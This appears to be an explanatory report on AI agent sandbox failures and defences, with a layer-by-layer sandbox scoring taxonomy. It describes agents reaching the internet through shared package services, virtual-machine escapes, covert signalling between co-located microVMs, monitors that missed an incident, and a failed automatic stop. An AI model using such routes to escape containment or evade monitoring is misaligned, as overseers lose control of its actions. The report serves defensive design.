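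A single piece of software can cause several safeguards to fail together. OpenAI's package service, for example, connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and also gave them a route around the network controls. A person who misconfigures two filters in the same way can have the same effect, as can a processor that runs both the sandbox and its monitor.

Monitoring can also repeat an agent's mistake. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read agents' reasoning after a run, on the three main incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. A network filter blocks the connection regardless of the agent's reasoning.

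### Changes to the network, the machine and the stop mechanism

Denying network access by default addresses open environments like those at Irregular. If the builder forgets a setting, the agent stays offline and the test may fail, but outsiders are safe. OpenAI went further by training and testing its most advanced models in an offline environment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that agents there search and browse stored web pages. The environment still has some outside connections so that staff can operate and monitor the runs.

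The trade-off is harder for users' agents, since many of their tasks need the live internet. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, acknowledges that because commands in Codex have no network access by default, they can't download software a project needs.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet indirectly in July, so denying network access by default would not have been enough to stop them. Designers can prevent this by giving sandboxes no services in common. For example, they can copy the necessary packages into each sandbox before a task begins, though an agent that needs another package then has to stop or request it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk sandboxes can reach, and Anthropic has retired some of its shared internal services. Separate services also make it harder for agents to exchange messages.

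Simulating fewer devices helps prevent escapes from virtual machines. Trail of Bits noted that even a display adds code that an agent might exploit. An agent that works from the command line does not need a display, so the designer can remove it without losing anything. Agents that operate a desktop do need one, so their sandboxes will have a larger attack surface.

Faster patching matters more when an agent can read about a flaw and try to exploit it within hours, but it protects only against flaws that somebody has already found and repaired. In the Trail of Bits trials, for example, updating the host did not end the escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic now also use their own models to search for weaknesses in their sandboxes. This may uncover flaws earlier, but a model that misses a flaw during testing may still find it in a later, longer run.

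Running sensitive sandboxes on separate machines prevents some leaks that no network filter can detect. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in separate microVMs on shared hardware could signal to each other when asked to, although most of the channels were slow. Separate machines remove the channels that depend on a shared processor, but not those that depend on shared storage or services. They also cost more than a shared server. The extra cost is easier to justify for an agent that handles secret keys than for one that edits a public website.

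A sandbox also needs a reliable way to stop an agent that has got out. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research agents gained limited internet access because of a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system detected this in under 15 minutes and a person began to review it soon afterwards, but the automatic stop did not work. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the delay with calls by American lawmakers for an emergency "kill switch".

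OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts less than a month before. The rule depends on people, and the run failed open, continuing while they decided. A system that fails closed would end the run unless the monitor kept confirming it was safe to continue. False alarms and broken monitors would then interrupt legitimate work, which may be acceptable for a training run but not for an agent halfway through moving a customer's data. After the incident, OpenAI added network blocks at two independent layers, paused training for 11 days and decided not to resume training that model.

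### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Companies describe very different arrangements as sandboxes, which makes them hard to compare. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project begun in March 2026, scores seven layers separately for how strongly each limit holds:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the confined program can ignore it.
- 2 means that software enforces it against the program, but an operator can change it.
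- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it is in place.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected is absent from the sandbox, as when a sandbox has no network device.

Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from what the company had made public:

| Layer | Question | His score |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | What separates the agent from the host? | Too little information |
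| Resources | Can it use up memory, disk or processor time? | Too little information |
| Files | What can it read, change or delete? | Too little information |
| Network | What can it contact? | 2 |
| Credentials | Can it see or use secret keys? | 0 or 1 |
| Actions | Can it do destructive or unauthorised things? | 0 or 1 |
| Records | Can people see what it did? | Partial |

OpenAI deliberately measured the models without their usual safeguards, which explains the low score for actions. The company's technical account supports the low score for credentials, since many sandboxes shared one credential for the package service. He could not score three of the seven layers, which is a good reason for companies to publish more about how their sandboxes work.

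The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. This rule would flag a sandbox that hides the user's files but lets the agent read a password, but not one that leaks data through a permitted site.

The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score at each layer. This is reasonable if the products work independently, but two products may depend on the same kernel or proxy, which the scores do not reflect. A combination could score well on every layer and still have the kind of shared weakness that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

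The scale also does not cover what happens after an agent escapes. Coder's chief executive points out that it has no score for stopping the agent or replacing stolen credentials, and that its score for records does not measure how quickly a person learns of a problem. On 20 September, detection was fast but the stop mechanism failed, and the taxonomy would not capture that difference.

The project has scored 26 products, but nearly all the scores are based on documentation rather than tests. Users can run the project's program inside a sandbox to check some of the claims. Sandboxes that only their owners can access need outside inspection, and Diario TI reported in late October that external evaluators had not yet verified all of OpenAI's fixes.
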